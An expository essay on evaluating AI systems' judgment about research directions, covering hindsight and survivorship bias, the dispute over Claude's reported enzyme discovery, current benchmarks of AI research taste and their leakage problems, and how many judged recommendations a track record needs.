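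The participants rated both versions of each case, which were spaced well apart in the questionnaire. Across 140 such pairs, they rated the decision with the good outcome higher 44 percent of the time and the one with the bad outcome higher 9 percent of the time. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and also found that outcomes affected the ratings.

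People also judge a decision by how the rejected option would have turned out. Baron and Hershey described a man choosing between a sure 200 dollars and an 80 percent chance of 300 dollars. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the sure money, they rated his choice at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. Similarly, a rival laboratory's success with the antibiotic compounds could lower the grade for recommending bacteriophages, even if the recommendation was reasonable on the evidence available.

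Differences of this size can put a careless adviser ahead of a careful one. Suppose graders who didn't know the results would give a careful recommendation 6 out of 10 and a careless one 5. Once graders know that the careful one failed and the careless one succeeded, they take a point from the first and add one to the second, which puts the careless adviser ahead by 6 to 5. If the AI system's estimate of 70 percent for bacteriophages was accurate, its careful recommendation had a 30 percent chance of failing and being marked down for it.

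Outcomes still deserve some weight. Baron and Hershey point out that when a judge can't see everything the decision-maker knew, the result can be evidence about the rest. This applies to an AI system, because its written reasons may leave out much of what influenced the recommendation. But a single result should not change a grader's opinion much. Suppose a good adviser is right 70 percent of the time and a poor one 50 percent, and the grader thinks an adviser is equally likely to be either. One success should raise the probability that the adviser is good from 50 to 58 percent, and one failure should lower it to 38 percent.

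### The neglected ideas that people remember

Hindsight also affects which cases reach the grader. People who defend an unpopular idea like to mention Wegener and continental drift. They seldom mention the expanding Earth, the theory that the continents moved apart because the planet grew. Geologists rejected that theory too, and they were right to. The Australian geologist Samuel Warren Carey supported continental drift when few of his colleagues did, then spent the second half of his career arguing that the Earth was expanding. Someone who knew only about his support for continental drift would think he had extraordinary foresight.

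Hindsight distorts the record through survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from the cases that lasted and forgetting the ones that disappeared. Suppose experts dismiss 1,000 ideas and 10 of them prove right. An adviser that endorses all 1,000 can point to 10 cases where it was right and the experts were wrong, but it was wrong about the other 990. A second adviser endorses only 20 of the ideas, and 5 of those prove right. It has half as many successes to point to, but 25 percent of its endorsements were correct, compared with 1 percent for the first adviser.

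Being wrong 99 percent of the time would be tolerable if each success were worth far more than a hundred failures cost. Even then, the first adviser would not help a director who could afford only 20 of the 1,000 ideas. Choosing 20 at random would yield 0.2 good ideas on average, and the adviser gives the director no way to choose better.

Selecting only the mistakes, by contrast, makes cautious advisers look foolish. An adviser that rejected 1,000 ideas, 10 of them good, would be right 990 times, but a critic could list the 10 exceptions, and few people would remember the rest.

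### Verdicts that change with time

In 1935 the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz began a series of operations to cut or destroy nerve fibres in the frontal lobes of psychiatric patients. He reported that 14 of the first 20 had recovered or improved, although he had followed them only briefly. Surgeons elsewhere adopted the operation, later known as lobotomy, and performed it on tens of thousands of people. In 1949 Moniz shared the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for discovering the operation's therapeutic value in certain psychoses.

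Many lobotomy patients became apathetic or could no longer look after themselves, and some died. Doctors turned to antipsychotic drugs in the 1950s and largely abandoned the operation over the following decades. An adviser who had recommended lobotomy research in 1935 would have looked vindicated after 14 years, but today almost any evaluator would consider the advice a terrible mistake.

An entry in a track record therefore needs the date of the verdict as well as the date of the advice. An entry that called lobotomy "vindicated" in 1949 would now be wrong without the date. The verdict changed partly because of new results, but also because doctors had an alternative treatment and people came to expect more protection for psychiatric patients. A later evaluator may therefore be judging the same operation by different standards.

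Historians have long criticised judging the past by the standards of the present. In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), Herbert Butterfield objected to historians who presented English history as steady progress towards the liberties of their own time and sorted people into those who had helped and those who had hindered it. "Whig history" is now a common term for such writing, including about the history of science. Fischhoff quotes a similar complaint from the historian R. H. Tawney, that historians create an appearance of inevitability by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed".

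Wegener's critics were right that the forces he proposed could not move continents, but a Whig history of continental drift would treat the critics as obstacles because the continents do move. The physicist Steven Weinberg defended some use of present knowledge, arguing that science makes real discoveries, so a historian who knows the right answer can better understand why earlier scientists struggled to find it. His defence is sound for judging whether a past theory was correct, but whether a laboratory in 1912 should have spent six years on continental drift depends on what its director could have known then.

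### The dispute over Claude's enzyme system

Companies also write reports of their AI systems' achievements after the outcome is known. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (September 2026) announced that Claude agents had discovered the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system, which Anthropic calls ART, occurs in bacteriophages. It consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a neighbouring gene, and a row of repeated DNA sequences. The repeats resemble those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for gene editing. Nobody yet knows what ART does.

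Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a recent PhD graduate of the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of New York Times reporting, gives his account that he first came across the enzymes in 2022, that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement, and that he had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and manuscripts to Claude.

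People supplied much of the direction. Anthropic's scientists chose the enzyme family and told the agents to look for interesting new examples. SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* reports that they also pointed the agents towards undescribed partner genes, but did not mention repeats. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that a 2021 paper had already described the enzyme in one bacteriophage, along with the non-coding region next to it. On Anthropic's account, Claude's contribution was to notice the repeats in that region and connect them with the neighbouring gene. The company's preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), cites session transcripts in which Claude spotted the repeats by reading the DNA directly.

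Outside scientists emphasize different things. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes Gustavo Sudre of King's College London, who sees a real shift in Claude having to judge for itself what was interesting, and the molecular biologist Ilya Finkelstein, who points out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Both observations are compatible with the transcripts. Claude seems to have picked a promising lead within a research direction that experts had chosen, which is some evidence of research taste but not of an ability to choose directions.

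What Claude had seen beforehand is harder to establish. Anthropic told the New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. Mestre told CNN, whose report Scripps News carried, that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more plausible that prior knowledge and human direction played a larger part than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. The transcripts are good evidence that an agent examined the repeats, but they cannot show whether something in its training made the pattern seem remarkable. The two groups may also have made the discovery independently, since Mestre says both analysed data from the same 2022 experiment.

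The number of unsuccessful suggestions is unclear as well. According to *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026), the agents examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases and narrowed about 3,500 candidates to 20 for detailed reports. The announcement concerned one of the 20. SMARTmania reports that an agent, in its log, called the stretch of DNA "spectacular". If ART becomes a gene-editing tool, that word will look like foresight. To judge whether it was, an evaluator would need to know how often the agents were equally enthusiastic about other stretches of DNA and what became of the other 19 candidates, neither of which the press coverage reports.

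Anthropic had been more informative a month earlier. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude designed 1,320 small proteins to attach to 15 targets. Outside laboratories made and tested them, and 354 (27 percent) worked. None of the 90 designs for one target worked. Readers can calculate a success rate from these figures, but designing a protein for a given target is much closer to execution than to choosing a research direction.

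### The co-scientist and the unpublished hypothesis

In February 2025 Google presented its AI co-scientist, a set of AI agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London had given it a question that their group had already answered in unpublished experiments. The question was how certain pieces of DNA come to be in many different species of bacteria. These pieces build their own protein shells but need the tail of a bacteriophage to enter a new cell. The group had found that the pieces can use tails from different kinds of bacteriophage, which lets them enter different bacteria. Within two days the system produced five ranked hypotheses, and the top-ranked one matched the group's finding. Surprised, Penadés asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

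The system had a considerable head start, though. In 2023 the group had published a paper showing that these pieces of DNA take tails from bacteriophages, and it gave the system that paper along with the question. The system still had to propose that the tails could come from a wider range of bacteriophages. Penadés later said that the parts of the answer had all been published separately and that the system had put them together. The group had also chosen the question knowing that it had an interesting answer, which a laboratory doesn't know when it is deciding what to study next.

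In one respect this was a better test than the enzyme search, because the group had its answer before the system produced anything and could not adjust it to fit the output. But the researchers also knew the answer when they read the system's five hypotheses, so they knew which one deserved attention, while anyone else would have had five ideas to test. The system ranked the matching hypothesis first, but a random ordering would do that one time in five.

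The four other hypotheses were not necessarily failures, since Penadés said that they all made sense and that his group had begun to work on one it had never considered. A more serious problem is that the record doesn't show how many other researchers gave the system a solved but unpublished problem and got nothing useful back. Misses are much less likely to make the news than surprising matches, so a success rate can't be calculated from the published successes.

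### Grading old advice more fairly

Dated records would remove much of the survivorship problem if they included all the advice given. A laboratory that asks an AI system the same question twenty times and files only the best answer is still selecting, but at an earlier stage. The records should also include the system's instructions and the documents it could read, which would have shortened both attribution disputes. They could not include its training data in a form that a director could check. Even complete records would not show how rejected compounds that nobody studied would have performed.

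Graders should also not know the outcome. Fischhoff's students could not disregard an outcome when he asked them to, and warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff later found that the bias shrank, but did not disappear, when people considered how the opposite result could have come about. Graders who don't know the outcome are easiest to find soon after the advice is given, but they will disagree with one another as much as any grant panel. By 2050, everyone qualified to assess the bacteriophage plan will know how it ended. An evaluator could disguise the case, but the argument may depend on the details that would identify it.

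A laboratory could also have one group grade the reasons for a recommendation without seeing the result, and another record what happened. The outcome then couldn't lower the grade of a sound recommendation that failed or raise the grade of a poor one that succeeded by luck. But an AI system can write a persuasive case for almost any direction, and its stated reasons may not be what produced the recommendation. If graders keep approving a system's reasons while its directions keep failing more often than it predicted, the graders are probably missing a fault in the reasoning.

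## What current tests of AI research judgment measure

Nobody can yet grade an AI system on decades of dated advice about research directions, because no such archive exists. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites an assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found no evidence that any of four leading AI developers relied on AI agents to set research agendas. Researchers who want to measure AI research judgment now need a substitute for vindication. They have used experts' opinions, the choices of scientists and journals, citations, later papers and the results of quick experiments, and a high score means something different for each.

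### Experts' preferences

Baig and colleagues built TASTE, their test of judgment about AI safety research, from proposals that an AI model wrote. They took 93 real proposals for four-month projects and had Claude Opus 4.6 infer questions that might have prompted them. The same model then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 such questions. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it alone, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores.

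Before discussion, when one researcher preferred one of two answers to the same question, a researcher from the other pair shared that preference 53 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Discussion did not raise overall agreement between the pairs, which was 49 percent afterward, and it did not bring separate grant panels closer together either. But when Baig and colleagues counted only revised scores given with strong confidence, agreement rose to 68 percent. Discussion seems to have improved the researchers' sense of which of their own opinions to trust.

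The transcripts help explain why the researchers disagreed. In 17 percent of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In 23 percent, the two expected different results from the same technique, and in 21 percent they gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. They estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with 77 percent of the answers. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent.

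Claude Fable 5 did best of 19 models, with 60 percent, and the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance. The 60 percent may also be luck. If all 19 models had guessed at random and independently, there would be roughly an even chance that at least one would do that well on 92 pairs. But Fable 5's score rose from 48 percent as Baig and colleagues let it reason for longer, which is harder to explain by luck.

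Fable 5 also got 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Models put too much weight on how directly a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. The director choosing between bacteriophages and the compounds is comparing two answers to the same question, so those 18 pairs are the most relevant, but there are far too few of them.

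A model that matched the researchers' 77 percent would have shown that it can predict the clear preferences of confident experts. Nobody has carried out the proposals, so the score would not show that those preferences were right. The two-point gap also excludes close calls like those on a shortlist. A model can also score higher by imitating the researchers. Some models improved when Baig and colleagues showed them examples of the researchers' preferences, but the models' explanations suggest that they had often just learned which techniques particular researchers liked.

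In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a narrower kind of judgment, whether models can tell if a proposed experiment could properly test its hypothesis. They extracted 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, left out the results, and used the reviewers' soundness scores as the correct answers. With an ordinary prompt, twelve models approved 74 percent of the unsound proposals on average. The reviewers had seen the full papers, so 12 researchers also judged 327 of the proposals without results. The models approved 65 percent of the proposals these researchers considered unsound.

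Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject anything that was not clearly strong. The models approved only 20 percent of the unsound proposals but also recognised only 36 percent of the sound ones, down from 92 percent. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. A laboratory could therefore make the same system lenient or strict by rewording its question.

### What researchers chose to do next

Trehan and Chopra tested whether models would pick the same next step as the researchers who did the work. They gave models the goal and results of a recent machine-learning paper, along with two possible next steps, one that the paper's authors had suggested as future work and one from a similar paper. The test used 80 pairs from 19 papers. A model got credit only if it picked the authors' suggestion in both orders, so random guessing would score 25 percent. Eight models scored between 45.0 and 67.5 percent.

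A rule that always picked the option whose wording was more similar to the paper's would have scored 80 percent, better than any of the models, so a high score could come from matching words. Authors' suggestions are also a weak standard, because authors can list future work with little effort and without committing to do it. In a pilot with ten people, who saw each pair in only one order, 61 percent of answers favoured the authors' suggestion, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

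Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' suggestion as the correct answer and are more interested in how the models depart from it. On 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models consistently preferred the other option. A director who consults several AI systems may therefore mistake one shared preference for several independent opinions.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared models with whole research communities. The researchers gave AI agents the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals from six models. They then measured how closely the proposals matched the papers people published in the same areas between January and August 2026, both in the earlier work they cited and in their ideas (problems, motivations, approaches and plans). The human baseline was how closely the 2026 papers matched one another.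 The agents reached about 26 percent of that baseline on citations and 18 percent on ideas.

The comparison somewhat favours people, because a paper from August 2026 could respond to one from January, while the agents could not read anything from after December 2025. The agents' proposals matched the human papers much more often on problems and motivations than on concrete approaches.

A research community can also be wrong about what to try, so a proposal that matches no human paper might be an opportunity everyone missed. To check this, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The proposals that matched no human paper got the worst ratings. This is fair evidence that most of them were weak, but it again relies on expert opinion, and Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators mark down highly novel proposals.

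### Journals and citations

Gong and colleagues reduced articles from eight social sciences to short pitches containing only the research question and theoretical framing. Models then had to say which of four tiers each article's journal belonged to. The researchers also trained some models on thousands of other pitches labelled with the correct tier. They recruited human judges in management, where the test had 120 pitches.

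| Judge of the management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Best trained model | 59.2% |
| Majority vote of journal editors and board members, leaving out ties | 41.6% |
| Average editor or board member | 36.2% |
| Average of 11 leading models without the training | 31.1% |
| Guessing | 25% |

Part of the trained model's lead comes from having learned the boundaries between tiers from 4,479 labelled examples. Claude Opus 4.6, which was given none, put 87 percent of the pitches in a single tier. When Gong and colleagues showed models two pitches and asked which was better, four models without the training were right 74 to 79 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for a trained one. Human experts also found tiers harder than order, with almost no agreement on the exact tier (kappa 0.047) but moderate agreement on the order. A director choosing between two directions needs only the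 order, so the smaller gap on pairs better shows how much the training helps.

A model trained on editors' decisions can beat the editors. Each decision reflects the merit of the work, the preferences that editors in the field share, and the moods, interests and misreadings of the people who made it. These personal influences have no consistent relationship with the text of the pitch, so they largely cancel out over thousands of examples, and the model learns the merit and the shared preferences. Goldberg's statistical models of clinicians' judgments beat the clinicians for much the same reason.

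Preferences that editors share do not cancel out when their decisions are pooled. Suppose that the variance in an editor's scores is one part merit, one part shared preference and six parts personal noise. Two editors' scores will then correlate at 2/8, or 0.25, which is typical of reviewers, and one editor's scores will correlate with merit at √(1/8), or 0.35. A model that learned everything except the noise would correlate with merit at √(1/2), or 0.71, twice the figure for an editor. Training it on more decisions from the same editors would not raise that figure, even though the model would match their collective judgment perfectly. If the editors undervalue replication attempts, the model will too, and more consistently than any one editor does.

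A high score on this test would show that a model can use a research question to predict where a field's journals place the work. Every pitch came from a published article, so the test includes no project that failed or that nobody pursued.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations on a much larger scale. From 2.1 million papers published up to 2024, they made about 720,000 pairs, matched by field and date, in which one paper had clearly more citations than the other. They trained models to pick the more-cited paper from the titles and abstracts. The best model was right on 82.7 percent of the test pairs and on 83.1 percent of pairs from 2025, which were later than its training examples. As in Trehan and Chopra's test, an answer counted as right only if the model picked the correct paper in both orders of presentation.

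These scores are impressive, and Tong and colleagues ruled out some easy explanations. The training still helped when both papers were linked to the same academic, so the model was not simply recognising famous authors. It also helped the model predict conference review scores and online attention. But an abstract usually reports the results, so the model is usually judging finished work rather than a plan.

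The task is much harder without the results. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) gave leading models of the time only the core idea of each of 38 papers on improving language models' reasoning, and asked them to rank the papers by how quickly they gained citations over 15 months. The models did badly with every prompt. The papers were also harder to tell apart than Tong and colleagues' pairs, because they were all on one topic and all had at least 20 citations. Mahajan and colleagues point out that nobody has checked whether people can do the task.

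*PreScience* (2026), a forecasting test from the non-profit AI institute Ai2, tests how well models predict the number of citations a paper will receive in its first year. The most highly cited papers were the hardest to predict. This is a serious weakness in an adviser, because a few projects can account for much of the value of what a funder supports.

Even a perfect score on citations would not show that a research direction was good, because citations partly reflect the money and people a direction attracts. Tong and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can miss papers that become influential late, known as "sleeping beauties". An adviser trained with this method would learn to avoid such papers.

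### Papers that appeared later

In *HINDSIGHT*, Jiang (2026) had a model produce 200 research ideas in ten areas of AI. Half came from a version of the system that could search papers from before June 2023, and half from a version that could not search. A program looked for similar papers among 27,589 that appeared over the next 30 months. Each idea received the score of its best match. That score depended 60 percent on citations and 40 percent on whether the paper had appeared at a leading conference. An idea with no match scored zero.

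The ideas from the searching version averaged 0.297, against 0.119 for the others, while an AI judge rated the two sets almost equally. Jiang concludes that the test detects a difference in quality that AI judges miss. But the median score for the searching version was 0.403, barely above the 0.4 that any paper at a leading conference gets automatically, so the typical successful idea seems to have resembled a conference paper with few citations relative to the rest of the collection. Reading real papers first may also make a system's ideas sound more like real papers, which would make a match more likely.

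A bigger problem is that unmatched ideas score zero, so an excellent plan that nobody pursued gets the same score as a worthless one. Rejected proposals leave the same gap in grant records. The scoring rule also complicates Jiang's finding that the ideas the AI judge considered most novel tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.29 in the searching version. Jiang takes this as a sign that AI judges overrate ideas that merely sound novel. They may well do so, but a truly novel idea is also less likely to resemble any paper from the next 30 months, so the correlation could be negative even if the judge were right.

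Jiang acknowledges that the test favours conformity and considers this acceptable in a measure of whether ideas anticipate real trends. This makes the test poorly suited to a laboratory that wants to find neglected directions. AI systems may already lean towards conformity. When Ai2 had models simulate a year of AI research, using each month's generated papers as input for the next, the papers grew more alike and covered a narrower range of ideas than human researchers had explored.

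### Backtests and leakage

Jiang's test is a backtest, in which a model judges past choices whose outcomes the testers already know. Investors test trading rules on old share prices in the same way. A backtest removes the wait for results, but it is vulnerable to leakage, in which information about the outcome reaches the model before it makes its choice. For example, current models have read about the pandemic, so asking one whether a funder in 1990 should have supported messenger-RNA vaccines mostly tests its knowledge of what happened.

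Jiang's precaution against leakage leaves a six-month gap. The system could search only papers from before June 2023, when the test period began, but its underlying model, Meta's Llama 3.3, had training data up to December 2023. Jiang describes the difference as a six-month margin, but the model may have read papers from the first six months of the 30-month test period. One of Jiang's successful ideas matched IP-Adapter, an image-generation method released in August 2023, within those six months. The model may have arrived at the idea without having seen the method, but the test cannot show that it did.

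Both versions of the system used the same model, so this leak does not by itself explain why one did better. But it does make the scores weaker evidence of foresight.

Other researchers took better precautions against leakage. Trehan and Chopra used papers from after the models' stated training dates. Tong and colleagues checked that their training still helped on papers published after the original models' release. Zhong and colleagues included two models trained before 2026. These matched more of the 2026 papers' ideas than newer models that might have seen those papers. If leakage explained the scores, the newer models should have matched more.

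Testing a model only on recent articles does not guarantee that it hasn't already seen the work. Gong and colleagues used only articles published after June 2025, but they note that they cannot inspect the training data of commercial models, and social scientists often circulate drafts for years before publication. The test pitches can also hint at the results, because Gong and colleagues prepared them from finished articles, whose authors may have reworded their questions after seeing what they found.

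Avoiding leakage also limits tests to short horizons. The outcome has to come after the model's training data end, and developers replace their models within months. A leak-free backtest of a model that a director would use today can cover perhaps a year or two of outcomes, while messenger-RNA vaccines took 30 years.

### Models that stop at a historical date

Training a model only on text from before a chosen date would allow a much longer gap between its judgment and the results used to check it. A few research groups have trained small language models this way, some on text ending in 1913. A tester could give a model whose text ended in 1989 the cases for messenger-RNA vaccines and for rival approaches, then compare its choice with three decades of results.

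A series of such models, with training data ending at different dates, would be even more useful. If a model backed continental drift only once its data included the ocean-floor surveys, it would be following the evidence. A model with data ending in 1912 that already backed the theory might have good judgment, or it might just accept new theories too easily. Testing whether it also backed the expanding Earth theory, which turned out to be wrong, would help to tell which.

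Models trained only on text from before 1989 will be weaker than the systems people now consult, because much less text is available from that period, so their failures would be weak evidence about current systems. Later knowledge can also enter through wrong dates and later prefaces in digital archives, or through modern examples that developers use to teach the model to answer questions. Testers pick the cases knowing how history turned out, and a test built from famous successes would repeat the survivorship problem. Results would still be missing for directions that nobody pursued.

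Gong and colleagues tried a limited version of the idea by training a model on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and testing it on articles from after June 2025. It was right 46.7 percent of the time, compared with 58.3 percent for the same model trained on recent articles, and it put far too many pitches in the top tier. Only the labelled examples were old, since the underlying model had already been trained on modern text. Even so, the drop in accuracy suggests that journals' standards can change noticeably within a few years, so a model may need information about what a field currently expects as well as what good work looks like.

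### Experiments that finish within days

New experiments largely avoid leakage because nobody knows their results in advance. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn set eight problems in AI development, such as choosing data to train a model on, and measured how efficiently models designed experiments to solve them. Each attempt was limited to five days and 40 hours of computing on a single specialised chip. The 24 human experts worked under the same limits and designed their experiments without AI help. The best human attempt at each problem became the standard.

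If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.30, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. This test provides stronger evidence of skill than any of the tests above, because its scores do not depend on anyone's opinion and can show a model doing better than the experts.

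Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick, reliable feedback, where scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and did not test the choice of problem. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four problems are too few to establish the size of the drop. They also classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component new to the literature. None of the human submissions had one either, so the problems may not have required invention.

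Kanke's test is closer to advice on research direction because the models choose their own questions. Six models each read seven new papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments for each paper, once working alone and once as a team of agents. They forecast the results and ranked each set of five before any experiment ran. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, with at most 45 minutes of computing each, so the low-ranked experiments have results too. Grant records almost never include results for rejected proposals.

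The models' rankings were of little use. The experiment a model ranked first was the most valuable one more often than a random pick would be, but Kanke could not show that it was a better choice than the first experiment the model had written down. The standard of value is also questionable because it rests on the opinions of three AI models, which judged the experiments after seeing the results. Two of those three were also among the six models being tested.

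The choices were also modest. Only about 5 percent of the experiments opened a new direction, and 44 percent appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that the models produced from the paper alone. For one paper, the four larger models all put the same check of the authors' argument first, whether working alone or in teams.

Kanke's results also show how an adviser could improve its record by setting easy targets. The predicted result occurred in 52 percent of the sound experiments from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, but in only 25 percent of those from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The two GPT models usually set a stricter statistical condition for success, and they proposed most of the experiments that went beyond the paper and were not obvious. A director who compared only success rates would have preferred the Claude models.

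### Good at experiments, poor at proposals

Claude Opus 5 was about as efficient as the best human experts on four of Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal problems, but it scored near chance on TASTE. Both results can be right, because a model that designs an experiment in TasteVal soon sees a score, so it can drop a bad idea and try another. In TASTE, it has to choose between two proposals without finding out whether either would work. Opus 5's multiplier fell when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, which fits this explanation.

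The tasks also call for different knowledge. Most of the better submissions in TasteVal combined or adjusted known methods, while the researchers in TASTE had to weigh how much a result would matter. An AI system might be good at one and poor at the other, which Kahneman and Klein would call fractionated expertise. For example, it might be excellent at finding the dose of bacteriophages that kills the most bacteria overnight, but unable to judge whether hospitals could ever use the phages.

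It is unlikely that the models lose marks in TASTE because their judgment is better than the researchers'. Disagreement among raters does limit even a perfect adviser's score, but the order of the proposals would not affect an adviser with superior judgment. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order, some models changed their estimates by as much as 25 percentage points, and the models that changed most tended to score worst.

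None of the tests combines a long wait for the outcome with good protection against leakage.

| Test | In place of vindication | Wait for the outcome | Result | Most that a high score would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | Confident experts' preferences | None | Best model 60%, experts about 77%, chance 50% | The model predicts experts' clear preferences |
| Ho and colleagues | Reviewers' scores for soundness | None | Models approved 74% of unsound proposals | The model recognises badly designed experiments |
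| Trehan and Chopra | Future work that authors suggested | None | 45.0% to 67.5%, chance 25% | The model prefers the authors' next step, or the one worded most like their paper |
| Zhong and colleagues | Papers that a community published next | Up to 8 months | 18% of the human level on ideas | The model proposes what a field is about to do |
| Gong and colleagues | Journal tier | Until publication | Trained model 59.2%, experts' vote 41.6%, chance 25% | The model predicts where journals place work |
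| Tong and colleagues | Citations | Under two years for the newest papers | 83.1% on papers from 2025 | The model predicts which finished paper people will cite more |
| *TastyBench* | Speed of gaining citations | 15 months | Models did badly | The model predicts early popularity without seeing results |
| Ai2 | Citations in the first year | One year | Highly cited papers hardest to predict | The model predicts early attention |
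| Jiang | Similar later papers | Up to 30 months | 0.297 with literature search, 0.119 without | The model anticipates trends, if nothing leaked |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Scores on fixed problems | Up to 5 days | Best model 2.30 times as efficient as the experts | The model solves a given problem with less computing |
| Kanke | Small experiments that AI auditors value | Up to 45 minutes of computing each | First choices beat random picks, but not clearly the first experiment written | The model picks small experiments that AI auditors will value |

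## How many judged recommendations a track record needs

A laboratory that finds these tests too limited could record an adviser's real recommendations and wait for the outcomes. A worked example, in which all the inputs are assumed, gives a rough idea of how long the record would have to be.

Suppose the AI system in the bacteriophage case recommends one research direction over another 20 times a year and is right 60 percent of the time. Tossing a coin would be right 50 percent of the time, so the system makes two more good choices a year than chance would.

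### Telling 60 percent from 50

One year of calls is far too few. The adviser would get 12 of its 20 calls right on average, but someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 25 percent of the time. The adviser would also get ten or fewer right about 24 percent of the time.

To plan a longer record, the laboratory has to decide how often it is willing to be wrong. Suppose it accepts a 5 percent chance of passing an adviser that is only guessing (the significance level) and wants an 80 percent chance of passing one that is right 60 percent of the time (the power). It only wants to know whether the adviser is better than chance, so the test is one-sided. The number of calls it needs is:

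n = [z_α√(p0(1 − p0)) + z_β√(p1(1 − p1))]² / (p1 − p0)²

Here p0 is the success rate from guessing, p1 is the adviser's, and the z values come from the bell curve: 1.645 for 5 percent significance and 0.842 for 80 percent power. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards institute's handbook of statistics, uses the same formula for a factory manager who wants to know whether the share of defective products has gone up. For the adviser it gives:

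n = [1.645 × 0.500 + 0.842 × 0.490]² / 0.10² ≈ 153

The adviser would pass if at least 87 of the 153 calls were right. The bell curve is only an approximation here, and NIST's correction for this would raise the number of calls needed to 163.

Beating a coin flip is a low standard, since the director presumably has some judgment. If the director is right 55 percent of the time and the AI system 60 percent, it would take about 1,200 calls from each to show the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends having both answer the same questions, because some of the chance variation then cancels out. If their successes correlated at 0.5, about 600 shared questions would be enough.

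The laboratory might also try several AI systems and keep the one with the best record. If it tried 20 systems that were all guessing, each on its own 20 questions, there would be about a 70 percent chance that at least one got 14 or more right. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, therefore adjusts its results for every comparison made, including those that a user might not have reported. It also cites earlier research showing that standard test sets are too small to detect many of the differences that papers report. *TASTE*, with 92 pairs, is also too small to detect some differences reliably. Even if the pairs were independent, it would fail almost 40 percent of the time to distinguish a model whose true accuracy was 60 percent from one that was guessing.

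### When the verdicts are sometimes wrong

So far the example has assumed that everyone eventually learns which direction was better. Suppose instead that the recorded verdict is right only 70 percent of the time. The adviser will look right when both it and the verdict are right, and also when both are wrong:

0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.54

A guesser still appears to be right half the time, so the visible edge shrinks from ten points to four. The number of calls needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the edge, so it rises more than sixfold, to about 964.

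| Adviser's true success rate | Calls needed with perfect verdicts | Calls needed with verdicts right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 3,860 |
| 60% | 153 | 964 |
| 70% | 37 | 240 |
| 80% | 15 | 106 |

An adviser that is right 80 percent of the time would therefore stand out fairly soon, even if the verdicts on its recommendations were unreliable. But we have little reason to expect that accuracy on close choices between good plans.

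The calculation also assumes that the verdict's errors are unrelated to the adviser's. Suppose the more fashionable of two directions is the better one half the time, and all the wrong verdicts favour the fashionable one. The verdicts will then favour the fashionable direction 80 percent of the time, so an adviser that always recommends it will look right that often but be right only 50 percent of the time. A longer record would make the laboratory more confident in this adviser.

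### Calls that have not resolved

Suppose the average wait for vindication is 15 years and each unresolved recommendation has the same chance, about 6 percent, of resolving in any given year. The waits then follow an exponential distribution, with some recommendations resolving within months and others taking 40 years.

A call made s years ago has resolved with probability 1 − e^(−s/τ), where τ is the average wait. Adding this up over T years, with r calls a year, gives the expected number of resolved calls:

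r[T − τ(1 − e^(−T/τ))]

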